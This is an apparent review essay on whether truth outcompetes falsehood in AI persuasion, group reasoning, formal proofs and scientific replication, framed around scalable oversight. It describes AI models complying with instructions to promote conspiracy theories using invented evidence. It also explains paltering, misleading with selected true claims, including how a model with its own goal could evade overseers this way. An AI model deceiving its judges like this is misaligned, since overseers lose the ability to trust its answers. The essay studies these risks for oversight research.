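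The preference is understandable, since one AI agreed with something the participant half believed and the other argued with them. But developers commonly train chatbots on users' ratings, and on these figures that training would have rewarded the wrong side, even though neither side changed minds significantly more than the other.

Some people were much easier to persuade than others. Pooling the four studies, Costello and colleagues estimated that the gap between promotion and debunking was 17.5 points for the quarter of participants who were hardest to persuade and 39.1 points for the easiest quarter. People who trusted AI changed their beliefs more in both directions, and people who used it often changed theirs less. Political views made no reliable difference. Choosing judges who are hard to persuade could therefore reduce the harm an AI does when it lies, but it would also reduce the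 benefit when it tells the truth.

### Four newer models and the reluctance to post

Study 4 randomly assigned 1,272 participants to one of four models that were among the most capable at the time. The experimenters gave every model permission to invent evidence, whichever side it argued. The table covers the conversations in which they told the model to promote the theory.

| Model | Average change in belief | Conversations in which it complied | Share of its claims that were false |
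| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21.4% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 argued *against* the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused to take part in another 15.6%, so its participants ended up believing the theory less. The other three models followed their instructions. When instructed to debunk the theory, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Gemini was better at debunking than at promotion, Claude was better at promotion, and Grok was about equally good at both.

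GPT-5.2 mostly didn't lie to its listeners, so its result isn't evidence that they can see through lies. Its developers had in effect decided which side would win before the conversation began. That may be a good policy for a public chatbot, but it only helps an overseer whose model is cooperative and knows the truth.

Study 4 also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share an opposing one rose by 22.2. By contrast, promotion increased willingness to share a supporting post by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and neither increase was quite significant. When promoting the theory, Gemini made no clear difference, and GPT-5.2 reduced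 willingness to share a supporting post by 20.8 points.

In conversations where the model did as instructed, debunking had about three times as large an effect as promotion on what people would post. The ratio across all conversations was 28, but this is misleading because GPT-5.2's refusals cancelled out most of the effect of promotion, leaving a divisor close to zero.

The asymmetry was just as large among people whose private belief hadn't moved towards the AI's side, so belief doesn't explain it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, since sharing something false can damage their reputation. This seems at odds with Twitter, where false rumours spread further than true ones. One difference is that these participants were ordinary people writing their own posts, whereas an unrepresentative minority who choose to retweet can make a cascade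 large. The posts in Study 4 were also imaginary. Still, judges might be more cautious if an oversight method asked them to defend their verdicts in public, under their own names, than if it collected private ratings, though Costello and colleagues didn't test this.

### Persuasion by number of claims

A weak case can persuade nearly as well as a strong one. The best-supported explanation is that listeners respond to how many specific claims they hear that look checkable, and can't check them during the conversation.

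Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in the UK. In each conversation, the model used one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Supplying plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. The correlation between a strategy's average number of claims and its effect was 0.76, with a very wide uncertainty interval of 0.05 to 0.99.

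*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence by comparing AI with skilled people. The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They had chosen the issues themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words.

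The experimenters then made the AI write at human length and speed. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and its advantage over the debaters, who had since had hours of coaching, disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, which suggests that inaccurate claims also contributed.

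This doesn't prove that the number of claims is the cause. Slowing the AI down also cut the number of words and gave listeners more time to think, although claims predicted persuasion better than words did. And coaching led the debaters to make 54% more claims per conversation without making them significantly more persuasive. If the number matters, it could be because each claim persuades a little, because a long list is more likely to contain an argument that suits the listener, or because people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't tell these explanations apart. The last would be the worst for oversight, because a judge who counts arguments will favour whichever side makes more of them, good or bad.

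An alternative explanation, the use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely", has less support. In the quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues found that these words accounted for part of Claude's advantage over human persuaders. But in the comparison with expert persuaders, the AI systems used fewer such words than the humans did, and adjusting for them did not reduce the AI's advantage.

Most of the persuasive effect wears off. When the experimenters contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human was no longer detectable. That is reassuring about elections held long after the conversation, but it doesn't help an overseer who has to accept or reject an answer as soon as the conversation ends.

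### What happened to accuracy

Models that persuade by supplying facts might at least leave people better informed. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims with a model that could search the web, and compared a sample of its verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But most of the changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

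- Telling one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence cut the share of accurate claims from 78% under the other strategies to 62%. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, one study found a fall from 70% to 56%.
- A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 points lower.
- In another test, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change the listener's mind most, and the chatbot sent that one. With open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2.

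In the combinations of model and method that persuaded best, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

These figures probably arise because a model under pressure to produce 25 facts in a ten-minute chat runs out of good ones and adds doubtful ones, not because lying works. When Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one model to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate but it did not become more persuasive. They also found no sign that inaccurate claims gave a persuader any extra advantage once they allowed for the total number of claims. The fabrication test was weak, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But the results from the four newer models fit the same explanation. When promoting conspiracy theories, Claude had about half Gemini's share of false claims and moved belief further.

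On this evidence, false claims don't in themselves help a persuader much, but listeners don't penalize them either. In the comparison with expert persuaders, the proportion of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt their partner had "lied or made things up". People also felt they had learned a lot just as often from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Listeners' reactions therefore wouldn't push a model trained only to change minds towards accuracy.

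### Paltering

If listeners can't check claims, someone else could check them, or the model could be told to make only true ones. Costello and colleagues tried the second approach in Study 3 by instructing the ordinary GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Promotion then raised belief by only 4.55 points, while debunking lowered it by 10.98 points, about as much as before.

Part of the drop came from the model not promoting the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. It often began setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points on average. In the rest, promotion had 64% of the effect it had in Study 2. When Costello and colleagues compared only conversations in which the model would argue either way, debunking changed belief by about 3 points more than promotion did, a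 difference that was only just statistically significant.

That 3-point gap is the closest these studies come to measuring the truth advantage, because the same model argued both sides under the same rule about honesty. The gap is small, and it comes from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned. The comparison with Study 2 is also weaker than a randomised one, because the participants in Study 3 were about ten years younger on average.

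Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering, and a model can promote a false theory this way. Suppose researchers have run 20 trials of a sleeping pill, of which 6 found a benefit and 14 found none. An AI promoting the pill describes only the 6 successful trials, with the right dates, hospitals and numbers of patients. A fact-checker who checks each claim separately marks them all as true, but a listener who takes the 6 trials as a fair sample concludes that the pill nearly always works.

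Checking claims one at a time fails here because no single claim is wrong. The choice of claims misleads the listener, and the evidence that would correct the impression isn't in the transcript. A checker has to know the research on sleeping pills independently to notice that 14 trials are missing, and in scalable oversight the supervisor lacks that knowledge.

Paltering also gets easier as the amount of evidence grows. If a useless pill has a 5% chance of appearing to work in any one trial, 20 trials will produce one success on average, and 200 will produce ten. A person might never find all ten, but a model that has read the whole literature could list them in seconds. An audience that responds to the number of claims would then be given ten accurate ones.

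Even in Study 1 of the conspiracy studies, where the AI was free to make false claims, only about a quarter of its claims for the theories scored as false, compared with 12% of its claims against them. Costello and colleagues found that the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 10.7 points in Study 1 and 11.5 in Study 2, not far below the averages for all pro-conspiracy conversations.

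A developer who rewarded a model for winning people over and penalised it only for inaccurate claims would therefore be training it to mislead people with accurate ones. The instruction in Study 3 did better than such a penalty probably would, because it sometimes led the model to drop the false conclusion. But this depended on the model changing its conclusion to fit the facts. A model with a goal of its own that required the listener to believe something could follow the instruction literally and choose its facts more carefully.

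### What the dishonest side could do

These studies conflict less than they appear to, because they gave the dishonest side different options. It did badly when Fay and colleagues confined it to falsehoods, and fairly badly in Study 3, where it could use only true statements. It did best in the quiz and in the other conspiracy studies, where it could mix true and invented statements. An AI system trying to deceive its overseers could also mix the two unless somebody restricted it. So the results in which the two sides did about equally well are a better guide to oversight than Fay and colleagues' result, in which truth clearly won.

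The listeners were also in different situations. Fay and colleagues' readers judged a short message written under an artificial rule, and an outright falsehood in it had nothing true around it to make it plausible. In the chatbot studies, people could raise doubts and get an immediate answer. A dishonest adviser can use that chance to explain away whatever the listener finds suspicious, just as well as an honest one can use it to clear up a misunderstanding.

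None of the studies gave the listener a second adviser with an interest in exposing the first, so they all resemble consultancy, which researchers have since compared directly with debate. Quiz takers couldn't look anything up, and nobody told participants in the conspiracy studies what the AI had left out until the persuasion was over. Debate relies on an opponent to point out the flaw in a lie, so a tie between true and false claims in these experiments isn't evidence against debate. The experiments do show that most listeners won't find the flaw on their own.

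The closest thing to an opponent was the correction at the end of the conspiracy studies. After an AI had promoted a theory, the experimenters told participants that it had probably misled them. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then read the earlier conversation and rebutted its false claims. Belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level in Study 1 and 3.2 points below in Study 2. In Study 4, participants who had talked to a debunking AI also had a corrective conversation, but the effect of the debunking remained. Debate depends on this pattern, in which examination weakens false beliefs but not true ones.

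But this test favored the truth. The correcting model was given the first model's instructions, including any instruction to deceive. The first model could not reply, and the experimenters had already told participants that they had probably been misled. In a debate, each side accuses the other of lying, and the judge gets no such warning.

A real opponent would also have to answer many claims. An AI writing at full speed makes about 37 in one conversation. If rebutting a claim takes three times as many words as making it, an opponent with the same word limit can answer only about 12, leaving 25 unanswered. A judge who is impressed by quantity will still credit the first side for those. Limiting both sides to short messages would help the judge keep up, but it would take as many words from the honest side as from the dishonest one.

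## Groups solving problems with a checkable answer

An adviser gains little by making many claims when one good argument settles the question. Psychologists have studied for decades how groups discuss questions like this, mostly puzzles in logic and mathematics. Their results are the strongest evidence that true claims can beat false ones through argument.

### The four-card problem

The best-known puzzle is the Wason selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. The proposed rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

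Most people pick E and 4, or only E. The right answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. E could have an odd number on its back, and 7 could have a vowel. K can't break the rule because the rule doesn't mention consonants, and 4 can't break it because the rule allows any letter behind an even number.

About 10 to 20% of people solve the task alone. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 70 to 80% solved it after discussing it in small groups, according to *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014). Later experiments found smaller gains, from 9% to 50% in one and from 20% to 63% in another, but these are still very large by the standards of psychology. When Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people in several countries to guess how well groups would do, every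 sample guessed too low, including a sample of psychologists who study reasoning.

Group members don't have to cooperate to learn to solve these problems. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu had participants compete in auctions instead of discussing the task, and they learned to solve it about as well as participants in ordinary groups. This is encouraging for debate, where the two sides also compete. But part of the improvement came from participants seeing in their earnings how well they were doing, and an overseer who doesn't know the answer can't provide that feedback.

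### One correct member, or two

*Group Cognition* (Levine and Smith, 2013) describes two rules from the psychologist Patrick Laughlin's research. Under "truth wins", a group gets the right answer if at least one member proposes it. This fits algebra and other problems whose answer is obvious once somebody explains it. Under "truth-supported wins", at least two members have to propose the answer. This fits vocabulary, general knowledge and analogies, where an answer is right or wrong but an explanation is less conclusive.

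The difference matters a lot when few people can solve the problem. Take five people who each have a 20% chance of being right, independently of one another. All five are wrong with a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%, so truth wins gives the right answer 67% of the time. Exactly one is right with a probability of 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 41%. Truth-supported wins fails in those cases too, which leaves 26%. A majority vote needs three correct members and succeeds only 6% of the time. The gap widens as the group grows:

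| Rule | 3 members | 5 members | 11 members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth wins | 49% | 67% | 91% |
| Truth-supported wins | 10% | 26% | 68% |
| Majority vote | 10% | 6% | 1% |

For a majority of five to match truth wins, each voter would have to be right about 60% of the time instead of 20%.

If individuals succeed 10 to 20% of the time, "truth wins" predicts that 41 to 67% of five-person groups will succeed. Moshman and Geil's groups did slightly better than that. Some groups probably worked out an answer that none of their members had at the start. Trouche and colleagues saw three groups do this on a different puzzle.

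The gains depend on members giving reasons. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the right answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups that could discuss it. It spread little or not at all when participants could only show each other their answers, a situation closer to a crowd rating claims independently.

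Groups also seem to be better at rejecting wrong answers than at recognising right ones. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991) compared four-person groups with four people working separately on rule-discovery problems. In the usual version, the experimenter has a secret rule about playing cards, such as "diamonds", and players propose a rule and then test it by choosing a card. The groups matched the second-best individuals at finding correct rules, but matched the best individuals at avoiding rules that the evidence had already ruled out. A plausible reason is that a single card can refute a rule but can't establish one. The result is encouraging for debate, where the honest side has to point out a flaw.

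### Arguments or confidence

Groups may follow a correct member only because that member sounds surest, since people who have solved a problem tend to be more confident. In that case, a confident liar would do equally well. Trouche and colleagues cite a 1997 study of pairs solving easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer when it was right, but 7 of 12 also did so when it was wrong.

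To separate the two explanations, Trouche and colleagues gave people printed arguments with no signs of confidence in them. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people think it costs 10. After answering, each of 42 students read a short justification by an earlier participant, either for the right answer or for the tempting wrong one. The justifications were about equally long. Students with a wrong answer switched in 18 of 40 cases after reading an argument for the right one, while students with the right answer switched in 0 of 35 cases after reading an argument for the wrong one.

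The zero is less impressive than it looks, because anyone who had worked out that the ball costs 5 cents had probably already considered 10 cents and rejected it. A second puzzle avoids this problem. Paul is looking at Linda, who is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say it is impossible to tell. After reading one argument, 39% of the 166 people who had given that answer switched, and none of the 19 who had been right did.

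Trouche and colleagues then changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another *married* person. The intuitive answer, that it is impossible to tell, is now correct. Participants read the same clever argument for "yes", which no longer works, alongside an argument for the right answer. Only 1 of 26 was persuaded by the argument for "yes".

Confidence predicted little about who would change their answer. Among people with the wrong answer to the original puzzle, 42% of the more confident half switched, compared with 36% of the less confident half. The results were similar when 87 Swiss students discussed the puzzle face to face, where a confident person could easily dominate. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. All 11 groups that started with a correct member ended up correct, including four in which the most confident member had a wrong answer. In five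 groups, one person convinced all the others, who had agreed on the same wrong answer.

These experiments come close to a fair test of the truth advantage, since ordinary participants wrote the arguments on both sides. Their main limitation is that the people arguing for 10 cents were mistaken rather than lying. A model trained to defend that answer might find better arguments.

### When the correct member loses

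Demonstrability is how easily people who didn't find a correct answer can see that it is correct once somebody explains it. Laughlin and a colleague, Alan Ellis, proposed four conditions for it in 1986, which Levine and Smith summarise:

- The group agrees on a system, such as arithmetic or logic, for working out the answer.
- There is enough information to work it out within that system.
- At least one member knows the answer and is able and motivated to demonstrate it.
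- The others can recognise a correct answer when they see one.

Few tasks fully meet all four conditions, and Trouche and colleagues' own experiments include some that didn't. One group of Swiss students rejected a member's correct answer, arguing that a widower, for example, might be neither married nor unmarried, so its members no longer agreed on the system. Trouche and colleagues left this group out of the 11 because they considered its answer defensible. Someone who picks the right option by luck also can't demonstrate that it's right, which may explain some of the earlier results in which confidence mattered more than correctness. In another study that Trouche and colleagues cite, people who alone had the right answer often kept quiet if they felt unsure of it.

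The results from a puzzle about buying and selling are harder to explain away. In the original version, a man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. He makes $20, but many people say $10, reasoning that he lost $10 when he bought the horse back. When Trouche and colleagues gave a version of this to French ten-year-olds, only 8 of the 13 groups with a correct member reached the right answer, compared with 14 of 15 on two other problems. Confident children often prevailed even when they were wrong. A correct child could add up the sums, but that doesn't show why the reasoning about losing $10 is wrong. An honest debater may have the same trouble if the judge needs to know both why the honest argument works and why the other side's fails.

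Discussion can make people less accurate when nobody in the group has the concepts that the problem requires. In a 1993 study, children gave more wrong answers after discussing a physics problem in groups than they had before. The problem depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed, and Trouche and colleagues point out that the arguments for the wrong answer may have been sensible, given what 13-year-olds know. This is the most worrying result for scalable oversight, because the judge may also lack the concepts that the problem requires.

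Matters of judgement, such as jury verdicts, are at the far end of the scale. A verdict may be objectively correct, but jurors usually can't prove it to each other, and Levine and Smith report that the larger faction tends to win. It has more arguments and more speaking time, and it can make dissenters uncomfortable. Majorities are powerful even in tasks with a right answer. In *Collective Cognition in Humans*, groups reconstructed sentences word by word after their members had tried separately. Of 375 words, they chose only 11 that a minority had proposed. Following the majority did little harm there because its choices were usually good. It would do much more harm on the Wason task, where the majority is nearly always wrong.

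### Facts that only one member knows

Groups can also fail when their members collectively have all the necessary information. Suppose three managers are choosing between two job applicants, Tom and Ines. All three know the same four points in Tom's favour. The six points in Ines's favour are split among them, two each. Each manager therefore sees four reasons to hire Tom and two to hire Ines, although their combined information shows that Ines is the better candidate. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

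Talking may not solve the problem, because a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each manager mentions each fact they know with a probability of 40%, a point about Tom, which all three know, has a 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, chance of coming up. A point about Ines, which only one of them knows, has a 40% chance. On average, the meeting brings up 3.1 points for Tom and 2.4 for Ines, so Tom still looks better. Real groups show this bias, and Levine and Smith report that it is stronger than the arithmetic predicts. Groups are also more likely to repeat a fact that everyone already knew, and they trust it more because other members can vouch for it.

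The group rejects the better choice even though nobody in the meeting lies or argues badly. In the same way, a panel of judges who discuss an AI debate before voting could overlook a flaw that only one of them had noticed. The bias is weaker when members know who is an expert on what, when a leader repeats the facts that only one person knew, and when the discussion lasts longer. It is also weaker when experimenters present the task as having a demonstrably correct answer, perhaps because members then look for proof instead of comparing preferences.

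An advocate for Ines who knew all six points would have good reason to raise them, so debate might avoid the sampling problem. The problem of trust would remain, because the judge may be unable to confirm a fact that only one debater knows.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians can now check a proof without a human judge. The program Lean checks every step of a proof written in its formal language and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, however persuasive it sounds.

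In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing open problem in quantum computing theory. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a low-degree polynomial's values stay between 0 and 1 but vary noticeably, at least one of its variables has a substantial effect on them. This implies that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need, because an ordinary computer can keep reading the most influential remaining variable until the rest hardly affect the answer. According to the company's paper, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found a complete proof on the third day of a run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it.

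Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he hadn't yet understood the proof of his own conjecture. But he believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone through it and understood it.

Aaronson had misjudged an earlier proof of the same conjecture, a 19-page paper that Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted in 2019. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, he describes working through it from start to finish, taking some background facts on trust, and concluding "It's great!" Another mathematician then found an apparently fatal flaw in one of the lemmas, and Keller and Klein withdrew the paper. Aaronson was an expert reading a clear argument, nobody was trying to deceive him, and he still missed the flaw. He understood this proof better than the 2026 one but had less reason to believe it.

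With a checker like Lean, a correct proof can be accepted even if it is terribly explained. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years and found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI. Its author would have lost a debate in front of a human judge. But the proof had a Lean certificate, so Aaronson was fairly sure it was correct before any person seemed to have understood it.

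Somebody still has to check that the statement in Lean means what people think it means, since Lean will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. This is much easier than checking the proof, because the statement is usually far shorter. The bigger limitation is that the question has to be stated formally. A chemist can't write "this molecule is safe to give to patients" as a theorem, and would have to rely on experiments that other people might not be able to repeat.

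## Failed replications and the scientific record

Scientists sometimes replicate a published study, testing its claim again with new data. The results are a strong test of whether true claims outcompete false ones, because the judges are trained critics who have years to examine a claim and something to gain from exposing a mistake. In the social and behavioural sciences, about half of published findings fail to replicate, and most papers that cite them afterwards don't mention the failure.

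### How often findings replicate

The newest large results come from SCORE, a research programme funded by the US defence agency DARPA. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. They drew the papers at random but could replicate only those for which they found a willing team and enough money. The median replication was large enough to have a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original.

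A replication counted as a success if it found a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. By this standard, 49% of the papers replicated. In 40% of cases the new study found no significant effect, and in 10% it found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it explains, so the share explained by the typical finding fell from about 6% to 1%.

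Earlier projects were smaller and got broadly similar results. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) reports that fewer than 40% of findings replicated in a large psychology project, compared with 61% of 18 economics experiments and 62% of 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. In SCORE, the replication rate ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but there were only 13 education papers and the differences between fields were not significant.

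These results don't show that half of the findings are false. Many of the claims are probably real but much weaker than the original papers reported. Tyner and colleagues tried to replicate only positive results, some of which will have overestimated real effects by chance. They also used 13 different definitions of success, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest figure comes from pooling the original data with the new data, so it partly depends on the results being tested. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to reach a conclusion. Methods that pool the two studies while correcting for bias in the original ruled out a zero effect in 59 to 81% of the SCORE pairs, but put the size of the effect much closer to the replication's estimate.

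Critics also often lack the material they would need to find a mistake. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that one part of SCORE looked for the data behind 600 papers and found it for only 24%. Teams then reran the original analysis for 143 papers and got at least approximately the same answer for 74%. The figure was 91% where the authors had shared both data and code, and 38% where the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. In another part, at least five analysts per paper reanalysed the data from 100 papers, each in whatever way they thought best. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, an unclear or null result 24%, and the opposite conclusion 2%.

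### Citations of findings that failed

Papers can stay influential after failing to replicate, which should not happen if researchers drop false claims. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy counted citations up to the end of 2019 for 80 papers from the three earlier projects. The papers that failed had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded, or about 16 more per year, and the gap did not close after the replications came out. They also read how later papers cited 34 of the failed ones, and only 12% of those citations acknowledged the failure.

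The press release described this as "153 times more" citations. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in a blog post also titled *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, pointed out that the difference was 153 more citations, not 153 times as many. He also thought it was a mistake to call a paper "nonreplicable" because a single replication missed a p-value threshold.

Differences between journals could also explain the citation gap. Papers in Nature and Science averaged around 40 citations a year, while papers in the top psychology journals averaged 3 to 6, so a surplus of failures in Nature and Science would create a gap by itself. The gap remained when Serra-Garcia and Gneezy compared papers within each project, and when they controlled for field. But it was largest for Nature and Science, where only eight papers failed, and in the full psychology project it was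 small and not significant. Citation counts are very uneven, so a few famous papers can change an average a lot. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* describes citations as no guide to replicability in either direction. It is safer to conclude from the 80 papers that failing to replicate doesn't reduce a paper's citations than that it increases them.

One of Gelman's readers raised a different possibility, that the replicators had picked famous papers they already doubted. This concern matters less for these three projects, because each started from the experimental papers in a set of leading journals over a fixed period.

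Surprise is harder to rule out, because surprising results attract attention and are also more likely to be flukes. Suppose 50 of 100 plausible hypotheses are true, but only 10 of 100 surprising ones are. If experiments detect 80% of real effects and report an effect in 5% of cases where none exists, the plausible group produces 40 true positives and 2.5 false ones, so 94% of its positive results are right. The surprising group produces 8 true positives and 4.5 false ones, so only 64% are right. If researchers then cite surprising papers more, false findings will have more citations on average, even though nobody prefers a finding because it is false. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suspect that reviewers also lower their standards for interesting results. They couldn't test this, but false findings would be cited more in this example even if reviewers applied the same standards to every paper.

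Researchers can often recognise a doubtful claim. When SCORE asked people to forecast which findings would replicate, the best measures of their forecasts were right 76 to 78% of the time. But researchers seem to cite papers for reasons other than whether they expect the findings to replicate, just as some people share headlines they would rate as inaccurate.

### Before and after the failure

Tracking each paper over time avoids some of these problems, since the paper is just as surprising after the replication as before. Von Hippel's *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022) followed 98 psychology articles from 2008 that other researchers tried to replicate in a project published in 2015. Compared with successful replications, failed ones reduced later citations by 5 to 9%, which was not significantly different from zero. Fewer than 3% of articles citing the original also cited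 the replication.

The best evidence for self-correction comes from a larger sample. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, collected 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate and estimated how many citations each would have received if it hadn't failed. Failure was associated with an average fall from 24.1 to 20.8 citations a year, or 14%, and the decline grew over time. They calculated that detecting the immediate drop reliably takes about 100 failed papers. Von Hippel's analysis and a second analysis of the same project, which Clark and colleagues cite, both used fewer than that and found no significant change, so the studies don't really conflict. Psychologists do seem to cite findings less after a failed replication, but the decline is slow and fairly small.

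The 14% estimate is uncertain. Clark and colleagues had no comparison group of papers without a failed replication, and psychologists were becoming more suspicious of small studies during these years. In one of their alternative models, the immediate drop disappeared, though the gradual decline remained. However, their count includes citations that criticise the original, so favourable citations probably fell by more than 14%. *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?* (Wallrich and Röseler, 2026) describes a study that uses a database of over 1,000 replications and matches papers that failed to replicate with similar papers, which should give a firmer estimate.

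Citation counts also don't show what the citing authors wrote. For *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) therefore read several hundred papers that cited four well-known psychological effects. They chose cases in which many laboratories had jointly run a replication at least 23 times as large as the original study and found essentially no effect.

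One case was ego depletion, the idea that using self-control on one task leaves people with less of it for the next. The classic experiment, from 1998, had 67 participants and reported a very large effect of about two standard deviations. The 2016 replication had 2,141 participants at 23 sites and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations. The share of citations of the classic paper that were favourable was 79% before the replication and 77% afterwards. The paper received 191 citations in 2015 and 199 in 2019, and only about a fifth of the later papers that cited it mentioned the replication.

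Citations changed more in another case, the claim that adopting a smile makes things seem funnier. Favourable citations fell from 88% to 78%, and the share of citing papers that mentioned the replication rose from 13% to 41% over three years. Researchers working closest to a problem may also be better informed. The ego depletion replicators had used a computer task from a small 2014 study, and more than 88% of the later papers that cited that study also cited the replication, though there were very few such papers.

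Some researchers had considered the replication and rejected it, which is legitimate. Hardwicke and colleagues found 60 papers that cited both studies and still cited the original favourably, and about half of them gave a reason. Among all the papers that defended an original finding, 45 of the 58 arguments were that the replication had used different methods or conditions. Eleven pointed to other evidence, and two questioned the replicators' competence.

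The argument about methods is hard to refute because no replication is exact. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 experiment that used President Obama as its stimulus. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. Each choice tests a slightly different claim, so a defender of the original can always say that the replicators chose the wrong stimulus. These claims have low demonstrability, in the sense used for group problem-solving. A short explanation of the bat-and-ball problem can show a student that the ball costs 5 cents, but no short argument can show a psychologist that ego depletion doesn't exist.

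Economists seem no better at this. Ankel-Peters and Fiala examined critical comments that the American Economic Review published on its papers between 2010 and 2020 in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* Other researchers rarely cited the comments, and even comments that identified serious problems made no difference to how often the original papers were cited. In a survey, the original authors and their critics often disagreed about whether the paper's contribution still stood.

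### How selective publication establishes a false claim

So far the question has been whether researchers drop a false claim once somebody has tested it and published the result. Often nobody publishes the result. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, modelled what happens when journals and authors prefer positive results. Let α be the chance that a test of a false claim comes out positive anyway. If every positive result reaches print but only a fraction ρ of the negative ones do, then the share of published tests that support the false claim is

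α / (α + (1 − α)ρ).

With the conventional 5% error rate, 1,000 tests of a false hypothesis produce 50 positive results and 950 negative ones. If researchers publish all the positives but only 10% of the negatives, the literature contains 50 tests in favour and 95 against, so 34% of published tests support a false claim. Suppose researchers also try several outcome measures, or drop participants who weaken the effect, until something is significant, and the false-positive rate rises to 20%. The same 1,000 tests then give 200 published positives and 80 published negatives, so 71% of published tests support the false claim.

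The 10% is plausible. Nissen and colleagues take it from antidepressant trials. Companies had registered these trials with the US Food and Drug Administration, so outsiders could see which ones were never published. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials as positive, but only 3 of the 24 negative trials as negative. They published another 5 negative trials recast as positive. Published results in social science look similarly one-sided. Tyner and colleagues estimated that 90% of the outcomes reported in a sample of 200 papers were statistically significant.

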